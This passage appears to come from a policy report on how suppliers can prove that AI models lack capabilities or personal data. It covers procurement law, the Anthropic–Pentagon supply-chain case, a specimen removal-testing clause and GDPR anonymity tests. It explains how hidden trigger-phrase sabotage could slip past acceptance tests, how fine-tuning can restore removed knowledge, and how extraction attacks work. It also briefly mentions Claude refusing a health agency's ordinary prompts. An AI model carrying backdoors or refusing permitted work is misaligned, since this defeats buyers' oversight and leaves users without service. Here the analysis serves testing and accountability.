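The claim would probably have failed in cybersecurity, because the dangerous skill of finding vulnerabilities overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A programmer has to recognise a flaw to fix it. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable reworked a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. If the company had said that it removed the ability to find vulnerabilities without any loss in programming, testers should have suspected that they had missed either some remaining ability or some loss. A claim about a narrow body of facts, such as how to grow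 a certain virus, would be easier to believe.

Testers would also need to look for abilities that nobody had tried to create, because a developer's account of what it meant to teach a model is poor evidence of what the model can't do. For some large lenses and mirrors, the US control list doesn't require manufacturers to measure how smooth the surface is unless they designed or made the part to meet the controlled limit. That is reasonable for optics, since manufacturers rarely achieve nanometre-level smoothness without intending to. But Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models could, although it hadn't explicitly trained them to do so.

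If a removal claim had passed these tests, Amazon's bypass would have mattered much less, because the model behind the classifiers would have lacked the skill. Anthropic would have had less need to know its users' nationality, and even a stolen copy of the weights would have been of little use for hacking. But BIS couldn't have checked the claim from an ordinary user account. It would have needed access to the model with the classifiers off, and permission to fine-tune it.

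## What suppliers must certify to government buyers

A government buying a model can write the tests it wants into the contract and can claim money back if the supplier's statements were false. How much it can claim depends partly on where in the purchase those statements appear.

The public-health agency bought Corvane-7 on the promise that the model had "no knowledge of dangerous pathogens". If Corvane makes that claim in its bid, the claim is a representation, a statement of fact that the agency relies on when choosing a supplier. If the contract repeats the claim as a warranty, Corvane is liable if it is false, even if Corvane believed it when signing.

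The agency can then run acceptance tests before it takes delivery. Under the standard US clause for supplies, acceptance is final except for fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and latent defects, which are faults that a reasonable inspection wouldn't have revealed. Corvane could argue that its model's recoverable knowledge wasn't a latent defect, because six hours of fine-tuning would have revealed it. Under the standard clause for commercial products, the government must also use its rights before the product's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. The agency plans to fine-tune the model on its virology library, which is arguably a substantial change, so it should test first.

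### When a false statement becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false request for payment. The supplier must have acted "knowingly", which covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. Private individuals can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money, so the engineer who ran Corvane's fine-tuning test could bring the case.

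Vague wording protects a supplier less than it might expect. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a defendant's knowledge depends on what it believed at the time, not on what a reasonable reader might have believed. Corvane couldn't defend itself by later finding a harmless meaning of "dangerous pathogens" that nobody at the company had in mind when it signed.

But the person who signs may never have heard of the fine-tuning test. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a similar problem in a case against SAIC, a contractor that had certified to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it had no conflicts of interest. The court threw out the False Claims Act verdict because the trial judge had let jurors combine what different employees knew, but it upheld the finding that SAIC had breached its contract. If Corvane's researchers knew about the fine-tuning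 result and its contracts manager had read only the model card, the agency would have a stronger case under the warranty than under the Act, unless the manager was reckless not to ask.

The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could influence the agency's decision to pay. This is harder to show if the agency keeps paying in full after learning of the fine-tuning result.

Contractors have some duty to report problems themselves. *Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program* (Federal Register, 2008) covers written disclosure to an agency's inspector general when a contractor has grounds to suspect a contract-related crime. A new way to recover knowledge removed from a model isn't a crime, so an agency that wants to hear about it needs a separate clause.

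### Certifying that banned equipment is absent

Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act is the closest existing model for an absence claim in US procurement. It stops agencies from buying telecoms equipment made by Huawei or ZTE, or equipment made by Hytera, Hikvision or Dahua for certain security purposes, if the equipment is an important part of a system. It also stops agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment, even in work unrelated to the government, so a bidder must certify that the equipment is absent from its own offices.

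The bidder makes this statement after a "reasonable inquiry", which the 2020 rule defines as one "designed to uncover any information in the entity's possession" about who made or provided the equipment. The inquiry doesn't have to include an internal or third-party audit. In practice, a company searches its purchase records and asset lists, checks its contracts with phone and internet providers, and asks the people who run its network. If nothing points to a listed manufacturer, it can sign without taking apart any cameras to check. The rule is stricter about what the company supplies to the government, because that statement isn't limited to what a "reasonable inquiry" would find.

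A contractor that later finds banned equipment must report it within one business day, then explain its response within a further ten business days.

Bidders are better off copying the definition and clause number from the invitation, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation is changing. A September 2025 copy of its *Part 52* marks section 52.204, where these clauses used to be, as "reserved". In June 2026 the FAR Council (2026), which maintains the regulation, announced twelve proposed rules to streamline all of it.

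"Reasonable inquiry" works fairly well for cameras because contractors can check who made them and search their purchase records. It would also work for some claims about models. For example, a developer that certifies it never trained on an agency's files can search its data inventories and training logs.

It is a poor standard for claims about capability, because it requires only information the supplier already has. It would catch Corvane, which ran the fine-tuning test, but a rival that never ran one could sign honestly. So could a software company that built a product on Corvane-7 after reading only the model card. A useful rule for models would have to require suppliers to produce evidence by running named tests.

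### What agencies ask AI vendors to document

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for US agencies, issued two memoranda on this in 2025. In the first, M-25-22, issued in April, OMB told agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. It also called for continued testing after purchase, and for vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. Such notice matters when a vendor has claimed that a model lacks a capability, because a new feature such as web browsing could supply knowledge that the developer had kept out of the model's weights.

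In December, M-26-04 implemented a presidential order against "woke AI". Agencies may buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. At a minimum, vendors must provide an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies that need more information can ask about training, evaluations and built-in controls. The order directs officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

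A claim that a model is unbiased is also a claim that it lacks something, and OMB accepts mostly documents as evidence for it. Documents may be proportionate evidence for a drafting assistant, but they would be weak evidence that a model lacks a weapons capability, since a model card was the first document to leave out Corvane's fine-tuning result.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, went further in March 2026 with a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). The clause would have required contractors to disclose any AI system they used in the work, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that it would also have overridden the vendor's licence terms and set requirements for managing changes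 to the system. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA then postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April.

On 17 June, GSA published a narrower version that concerns the protection of government data processed by a language model. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that its duties extend down the supply chain to developers who may have no contract with the government. Extending duties this way would be valuable in a clause about missing capabilities, because only the developer is likely to have the reference model and the full test results.

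Two other changes would be less helpful there. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the revision exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties, and that the government must give written notice and a chance to fix a breach before it ends a contract for cause. A developer might describe its removal method as a trade secret, and nobody can fix a breach that consists of releasing open weights that still contain the knowledge. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

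British guidance is less demanding. The Cabinet Office's 2025 procurement policy note, PPN 017, gives buyers sample questions about whether bidders used AI to write a bid and whether they will use it to deliver the service. It also advises buyers to take proportionate steps to stop bidders from training AI systems on confidential tender documents. A buyer who follows the note learns where bidders use AI, but gets no evidence that a model lacks a capability.

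English law is tougher on suppliers once a false statement has led to a contract. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the supplier has to pay damages unless it proves that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to do so. Under the US False Claims Act, the government has to prove the supplier's knowledge. Corvane would struggle to prove reasonable grounds in England with the fine-tuning result in its files.

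### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested another kind of claim about a missing capability, that a supplier cannot alter or disable a model its customer is using. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. On 3 March Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

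The reasons were in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with a declaration from its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the main points:

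- Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor and can't access, alter or shut it down afterwards.
- A model in use doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one.
- Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor gives them risk scores, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't interfere with the model.
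- Cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new model before approving it for use, without Anthropic's supervision.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch". Its cleared engineers can access a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission. The company had also offered contract wording that gave up any veto over operations.

The government's strongest specific evidence was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made Michael doubt whether the company would let the software keep working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects the question to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive had told the Pentagon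 before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the California court that the danger was a new version that Anthropic had poisoned, and that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

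Anthropic's evidence for the narrow claim about a model already in use is good. It came from an employee with an interest in the result, and no neutral expert inspected the system for the court. But the government had strong reason to look for a back door on networks it controlled, and it identified none. This kind of claim is also much easier to check than a claim about what a model knows, because an inspector can list the network connections and the people with access, and compare the file in use with the file the supplier delivered.

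The Pentagon's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sudden shutdown. Michael told Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. The Pentagon could reply that it needed the time to replace a tool its forces were using.

The later argument about updates is technically stronger. A supplier can influence a model without staying connected to it, by training refusals or hidden behaviour into the weights before delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Those refusals weren't hidden, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. Sabotage would be harder to detect if the bad behaviour were triggered by a rare phrase that testers were unlikely to try.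 The model would then pass the Pentagon's tests, which wouldn't show how it responds to that phrase.

However, the same is true of every supplier of large language models. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government was left with its statement that it didn't trust Anthropic.

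### Two courts, two definitions

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law behind that designation covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The court read this as covering covert acts, and saw no reason to infer that a company would turn to sabotage because it had argued openly about contract terms. It found that the officials hadn't shown that they had seriously considered less intrusive measures, and that they had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

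The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Congress assigned challenges under that Act to the D.C. Circuit. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested leaving the kill switch aside, because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

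Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law more broadly. In their view, anyone who could "manipulate" how a product is built or runs, and so withhold one of its functions, can pose a supply-chain risk, even without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch didn't settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower law. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

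Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law was not meant to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

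The majority is right that a buyer of AI has to worry about the next version as well as the current one, but the buyer can keep the current version running while it tests the next one, and refuse the next one if it fails. Anthropic's brief had proposed acceptance criteria as a milder alternative, but the majority accepted the Secretary's preference for a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining each use.

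The ruling leaves suppliers with a standard that no claim of absence can meet. A developer can show that it has no access to a deployed model, but not that it has no influence over models it has yet to train. The majority's reading might even count against a developer that removed a dangerous capability for safety, because the removal would have changed the product's design to deny a function. Such a developer should get the buyer's written agreement to the removal. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also objects that the decision leaves contractors more uncertain.

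The ruling may not last, because Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse updated its page on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

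### A specimen clause for a removed capability

The clause below is an example written for Corvane, an invented supplier, and its customer. No agency uses it, and a lawyer would have to adapt it for a real contract.

1. *Versions.* This clause covers the model file identified by the digital fingerprint in Annex A, and every update. The Agency may keep using the earlier version until an update has passed the tests below.
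2. *Claim.* The Supplier warrants that the Model gives no more help with growing virus V than the Reference Model, which the Supplier trained from scratch without the material listed in Annex B.
3. *Tests.* A laboratory that the Agency chooses will test the file with all filters off. It will put 2,000 questions to both models, in each format and language listed in Annex C. The Model passes if the laboratory can be 95% confident that its true score is less than 5 percentage points above the Reference Model's in every format and language.
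4. *Attacker's effort.* The laboratory will spend up to $50,000 and 30 days trying to restore the capability, including by fine-tuning. It will first show that its methods work on a model known to have the capability. The Model passes if it needs at least 90% as many training steps as the Reference Model to reach a score of 50%.
5. *Disclosure.* The Supplier has given the Agency the results of every recovery test that it has run or commissioned on the Model, whatever the outcome.
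6. *Failures.* The Supplier will report any result that contradicts this clause within one business day of learning of it. Within ten further business days it will supply the method, the number of attempts and the number of successes.
7. *Remedy and term.* If the claim proves false within two years of acceptance, the Agency may return the Model and recover the price, even if it has fine-tuned the Model since.

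A test with too few questions can fail an honest supplier by chance. Suppose both models truly score 27%. With 600 questions in one format, the uncertainty in the difference is so large that the Model would fail nearly 40% of the time. With 2,000 independent questions, it would fail about 3% of the time. Each added format or language raises the risk again, so the agency should include only those it cares about.

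The reporting deadlines come from Section 889. The disclosure paragraph requires more than a reasonable inquiry, because the supplier must hand over what it found. The paragraph is also a statement about the supplier's own records, so it is easier to prove false than a statement about a model's knowledge. A company official who signed it without asking the research team would have trouble denying recklessness.

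Given its fine-tuning result, Corvane couldn't honestly sign this clause for Corvane-7 unless the reference model learned the subject about as quickly. It might still offer a hosted product with a classifier and promise a certain block rate, like the rate Anthropic reported before the government lifted the June export order. The contract should then describe what the agency is buying as suppression.

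Suppliers will object most to the reference model, because retraining a large model can cost far more than the contract is worth. The parties could agree on a cheaper substitute if the contract names it and accounts for the weaker comparison. The whole clause would be a waste of money for a chatbot that answers questions about office hours.

Corvane's promise also doesn't cover the agency's plan to fine-tune the model on its own virology library. Even a model trained on no text about virus V would start to learn the subject from that library, without Corvane breaking its promise. The agency would have to treat the fine-tuned model as having the capability and limit who can use it.

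## Evidence of deletion and anonymity under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, puts the burden of proof on every organisation that holds personal data, whatever it has promised by contract. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased. Under Article 5(2), the accountability rule, a "controller" (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must follow the law's principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. So if a customer asks a shop to delete a record, the shop must be able to show that the record is gone, and the customer doesn't have to prove that the shop still has it.

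A person can use the right to erasure on six grounds, for example because the controller no longer needs the data, used it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. The controller can refuse on five grounds, including freedom of expression, a legal duty to keep the data, and scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. It normally has one month to answer and can take two more for a complex request.

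### Proof of ordinary deletion

*Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers*, published in February 2026 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, reviews how organisations handle erasure requests. For the review, 32 authorities collected answers from 764 controllers, most of which had received no requests in the previous two years. The authorities had contacted almost 8,000 organisations, and many of those that replied did so voluntarily, so the least compliant organisations may be missing.

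The review recommends that controllers verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it, but it names no form of proof that always suffices. It praises software that automatically records each deletion. Such a record shows that a command ran on the systems it covers, but copies may remain elsewhere, as the review found. One controller assumed that personal data in emails didn't count, and others kept customers' data after they closed their accounts. A deletion log is therefore convincing only alongside a map of where the organisation keeps personal data, which the EDPB also recommends.

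Half of the authorities that replied had concerns about backups. Many controllers wait until a new backup overwrites the old one, and some take so long that an authority couldn't tell whether they were deleting "without undue delay", as Article 17 requires. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup may be unwise, since backups are meant to survive an attack intact. In that case the controller should keep a list of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup. An organisation may therefore still hold data for a time after telling someone it has been erased, provided it has a reliable way to stop the data from returning to use.

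Many controllers anonymise records instead of deleting them, to keep them for statistics. This is lawful if nobody can identify the person any more. But several authorities found controllers that had only masked part of the record or pseudonymised it, replacing the name with a code that someone could link back to the person. According to the EDPB, neither meets the requirements for deletion. Masking a name in a file is much like suppressing an answer in a model, because the underlying information can remain in both cases.

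Enforcement has mostly concerned simpler failures. Malta's authority ordered a car insurer to erase the details of someone who had asked for a quotation and never bought a policy. Finland's authority fined a private parking company €75,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring requests and having no method for dealing with them. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As the EDPB describes these cases, the dispute was over whether the organisation had to delete the data or had tried to, so they offer little guidance on how a company could prove a deletion to an inspector.

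### When a model counts as anonymous

An inspector can't check whether a trained model contains someone's data by looking up a record. In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data itself contains personal data. The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model, so nobody can demand erasure from it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that unlawful training shouldn't affect later use of a model that is truly anonymous, although an authority can still act against the training.

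The opinion rejects the idea that every trained model is anonymous, and leaves authorities to decide case by case. A model meant to supply personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous. Any other model has to meet two conditions:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
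- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, given "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Authorities should consider how much time and money an attack would take, what other information the attacker might have, and how the technology is developing. They should also consider attacks by people who were never supposed to have access. A model that anyone can download may need to withstand more kinds of attack than one used only by a company's employees.

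The EDPB doesn't set a numerical threshold for "insignificant". One would have been hard to choose because a leaked diagnosis can do much more harm than a leaked shoe size. But without a threshold, two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

The opinion describes three kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive. The first concerns design: which sources the developer chose, how it reduced the personal data in them, whether it used methods such as differential privacy (noise added during training), and what it did to the outputs. The second comes from audits, code reviews and similar checks that the developer built the model as designed. The third comes from attack tests, such as whether the model repeats its training text, whether an attacker can tell if a person's record was in the training data (membership inference), and whether an attacker can reconstruct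 records from the model. The opinion adds that passing a test of well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

### Two files for one model

Suppose Corvane, the invented developer from earlier sections, sells hospitals a small model that suggests the next few words as a doctor types a letter. Corvane trained the model from scratch on letters about 400,000 patients and says the model is anonymous. The left-hand column below lists the documents that, according to the opinion, an authority should ideally find in Corvane's file. The other columns are invented.

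| Document | A file that meets the list | A file that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not making one | Corvane made it before training and revised it after the tests | "Not needed, because the model is anonymous" |
| Advice from the data protection officer | The officer objected to letters from a rare-disease clinic, and Corvane left them out | The officer first saw the file after the launch |
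| Design measures, with the attackers they are meant to stop | Covers a curious doctor, a dishonest employee and a thief with the weights; lists the measures for each hospital's letters | "We removed all names" |
| Measures at every later stage that reduced or checked for personal data | Logs and an outside code review confirm that the privacy noise was on throughout training | A training plan, with no record that anyone followed it |
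| Evidence of resistance to attack, with who tested, when, how and what they found | A calculation of the privacy limit, and an outside laboratory's attacks on the weights | Employees asked the finished product 200 questions, with its filter on |
| Information for customers and patients, including remaining risks | States the limit, the version tested and how to report a leak | "Contains no patient data" |

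In the second file, the reason for skipping the impact assessment assumes what the file is supposed to prove. The 200 questions might support a claim about the filtered product, since the 3/n rule puts the leak rate below 1.5% for questions of that kind. They don't test what someone who stole the weights could extract.

The first file is much better, but its test results alone would not show that the risk is insignificant for every patient, as the condition requires. Suppose the laboratory had Corvane add letters about 2,000 invented patients to the training data, then tried to extract their details and failed every time. Suppose it also recovered details of 640 of them from a copy trained without the privacy noise, which shows that the attack method works. The 95% upper bound on the extraction rate would still be 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If the invented patients were typical of the real ones,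 up to 600 of the 400,000 real patients could be exposed. If some real patients were more unusual than any of the invented ones, the bound wouldn't cover them.

The privacy calculation fills much of this gap because it holds for each patient, however unusual. Suppose Corvane's noise gives ε = 1 per patient. Leaving δ aside, any attack is then at most 2.7 times as likely to succeed as it would be if the patient's letters had never been in the data. If an attacker would have had a one-in-a-million chance of getting somebody's exact diagnosis and admission date, the chance is now at most 2.7 in a million. The noise protects membership less well. An attacker who is 50% sure that someone was a patient could become up to 73% sure, which would matter a lot if all the letters came from an HIV clinic. An authority might reasonably accept the risk to diagnoses and admission dates but reject the risk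 to membership.

If an authority can't confirm from a file like the second one that Corvane took effective measures, it may find a breach of Article 5(2), even if no patient's details have leaked. The EDPB stresses that a "mere assertion of anonymity" doesn't exempt a model from the GDPR. The authority would then also check whether Corvane met its other duties, such as having a legal basis for using the letters. If it found that Corvane had used them unlawfully, it could impose a fine or order Corvane to erase part of the training data. Where that isn't possible, it could order Corvane to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this would be proportionate. It may take into account that Corvane could retrain the model instead.

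If the model does contain personal data, a hospital that uses it should also have made an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. The EU declaration of conformity for a high-risk AI system includes a statement that the system complies with data protection law, but the EDPB notes that a company's own declaration may not be conclusive.

### Hamburg's argument that models store nothing

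Five months before the opinion, the Hamburg DPA's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argued that language models store no personal data, which would make such files unnecessary for them. On this view, people can demand access to, or erasure of, a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not anything in the model. A company that trains a model unlawfully is responsible for doing so, but this doesn't make later use of the model unlawful.

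Hamburg's argument starts from how a model processes text. A program first splits the text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns how likely each token is to follow others. "Mü" might precede "ller" in a surname or "he" in "Mühe", the German word for effort. Hamburg considers these likelihoods facts about language, not about Mia Müller. In the EU Court's earlier cases, by contrast, an item such as a vehicle identification number or an exam answer pointed to one person or to something that belonged to them.

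This part of the argument doesn't establish anonymity, because a computer also stores an ordinary letter as small units that mean nothing on their own, and nobody thinks that makes the letter anonymous. Anonymity depends on whether someone can recover the sequence. Researchers have sometimes done so, as Gupta and colleagues did with a model treated to forget an invented author. Article 17 protects individuals, so recovering a single person's record is enough, even though Hamburg is right to reply that nobody can reconstruct the whole training set from a model. The EDPB considers that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the link, and that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters.

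Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger. Under EU case law, data counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by means that are legal and don't take disproportionate time, money or labour. Hamburg argues that extraction attacks take expertise, may be illegal in Germany, and usually need the original training data to confirm that an output was memorised rather than guessed. These points may hold for a particular model, but that depends on the model and on the attacks available at the time, so they are a better argument for testing each model than for a rule covering all of them. An attacker may also be able to check an output without the training data, for example by calling an extracted phone number.

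Hamburg's paper cites guidance from October 2023 in which Denmark's authority also treated a model as the result of processing personal data, comparable to a statistical report. The authority in the German state of Baden-Württemberg disagreed. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, it wrote in October 2024 that numbers can be used to identify a person, and that providers must assess whether third parties can obtain personal data as output. The EDPB's opinion doesn't bind companies directly, but national authorities should take the "utmost account" of it, so a developer who relied on Hamburg's paper today would be taking a considerable risk.

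### When the French authority expects an attack test

France's authority, the CNIL, has turned the opinion into a procedure. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) asks every provider that trained a model on personal data to carry out and document an analysis. It lists signs that the model may have memorised some of the data:

- The training data contains names, faces, exact dates of birth or similar details.
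- Some people in it are unusual, or some records appear more than once.
- The model has many parameters for the amount of data, or fits the data too closely.
- The provider trained or fine-tuned it on personal data without a method such as differential privacy.
- The model generates text, images or sound like those it learned from.
- Researchers have successfully attacked similar models.

A single sign of memorisation may be enough to require an attack test, and a model that shows none may still have memorised training data. In one of the CNIL's examples, a model predicts lung cancer from patients' addresses, medical histories and habits. A few patients come from areas with little data, and an attacker might learn from the model's scores that one of them has cancer, which is enough reason to test the model. Few large language models could avoid a test under these criteria.

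Testers should start with the easiest attacks. The CNIL gives the example of a hospital that takes a model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple questions extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop there if it assumes that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed they are. This is a sensible way to save effort, because a developer who stops early has to treat the data it didn't test as extractable.

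The CNIL also offers a second route to a provider whose model contains personal data. The provider can put the model inside a system that makes extracting the data very unlikely, for example by limiting access and altering the outputs. The use of that system may then fall outside the GDPR, although the model itself doesn't. The provider must always test the system with attacks, and no user, even a malicious one, may be able to reach the model by means reasonably likely to be used. A provider that releases the model's weights can't use this route. The CNIL counts safeguards in the provider's favour, whereas the Commission doesn't when a provider contests a systemic-risk classification under the AI Act.

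An analysis can go out of date, so providers should check it regularly against new attacks. If someone extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the provider may have to report a breach to the CNIL within 72 hours. The provider isn't necessarily at fault if its analysis was sound and the new attack was unforeseeable. In serious cases, the CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

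Small developers may struggle to run the tests. The CNIL's *PANAME* describes an 18-month project with France's cybersecurity agency and other partners to build a software library of privacy tests that would be at least partly open source. If authorities and developers used the same tests, their results would be easier to compare, but attackers could also study the library.

### Personal data for one company and not for another

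In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had invited a failed bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes instead of names, and hadn't told the writers that it would. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, found that the SRB should have told them.

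*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), the court's press release, sets out three findings. An opinion is so closely linked to the person who holds it that it relates to that person without further analysis. Pseudonymised data isn't personal data "in all cases and for every person", because the codes may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. The duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them, so the SRB had to tell the writers about Deloitte even if Deloitte couldn't identify them. According to Mondaq's *The art of staying anonymous confirmed European court decides*, the test for a recipient is whether the risk of identification is "non-existent or insignificant". The EDPB had also used the word "insignificant" for models nine months earlier.

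The case did not involve AI, but under its reasoning the same weights could be personal data for Corvane, which has the letters and can check the outputs, and anonymous for a hospital that can only enter prompts. That would help customers more than developers. It offers little to the developer of an open-weight model, since the weights reach people with every kind of skill and background knowledge. The ruling also only partly helps Hamburg. It supports the view that identifiability depends on what a given party can realistically do, but in its finding about opinions the court interprets "relates" broadly, and Hamburg's token argument depends on the meaning of that word.

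The European Commission tried to write this approach into the law. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have made the GDPR's definition of personal data depend on who holds the data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains that another provision, Article 41a, would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymisation takes data outside the GDPR.

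The member states resisted these changes. The IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that a draft of 20 February 2026 dropped the new definition. By June the Council had deleted both provisions. Truth on the Market, which had supported them, objects that the body that enforces the law will now also decide its scope. The objection has some force, because the "insignificant" test leaves so much to the authorities' judgement. But the Commission's definition would also have made it easier for a company to declare data anonymous based on its own claims about what it couldn't do.

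The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council still has to negotiate with the Parliament, so for now developers must work with the existing definition, the court's reading of it and Opinion 28/2024. The EDPB is also preparing anonymisation guidelines that take the ruling into account.

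### What developers do when someone asks

A developer who receives an erasure request first has to find out whether the model has memorised anything about the person. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) acknowledges that developers generally can't locate everything a model has memorised about someone. The developer may ask the person for help, such as the prompts that brought the data out. The developer should also check whether the data came from the model or from a web search or database connected to it, because deleting an entry from a database is easy. If the developer finds nothing but can't rule out that the model memorised the person's data, the CNIL recommends telling the person so.

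The CNIL considers deleting the data from the training set and retraining the model the most effective remedy. A developer can handle requests together in its next scheduled retraining, using a filter in the meantime. It should then make sure that customers replace the old version.

When retraining would be disproportionate, the developer can use output filters alone, if it shows that they are effective and that users can't get round them. Companies already rely on filters. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about that person. Later that year, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers whenever it was about to write certain names.

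A list of blocked names affects everyone who shares a listed name, and it can reveal who asked for erasure. The CNIL therefore prefers general rules that detect and replace any kind of personal data in the output. It warns that a list can make membership inference easier, because the filter changes the pattern of the model's answers.

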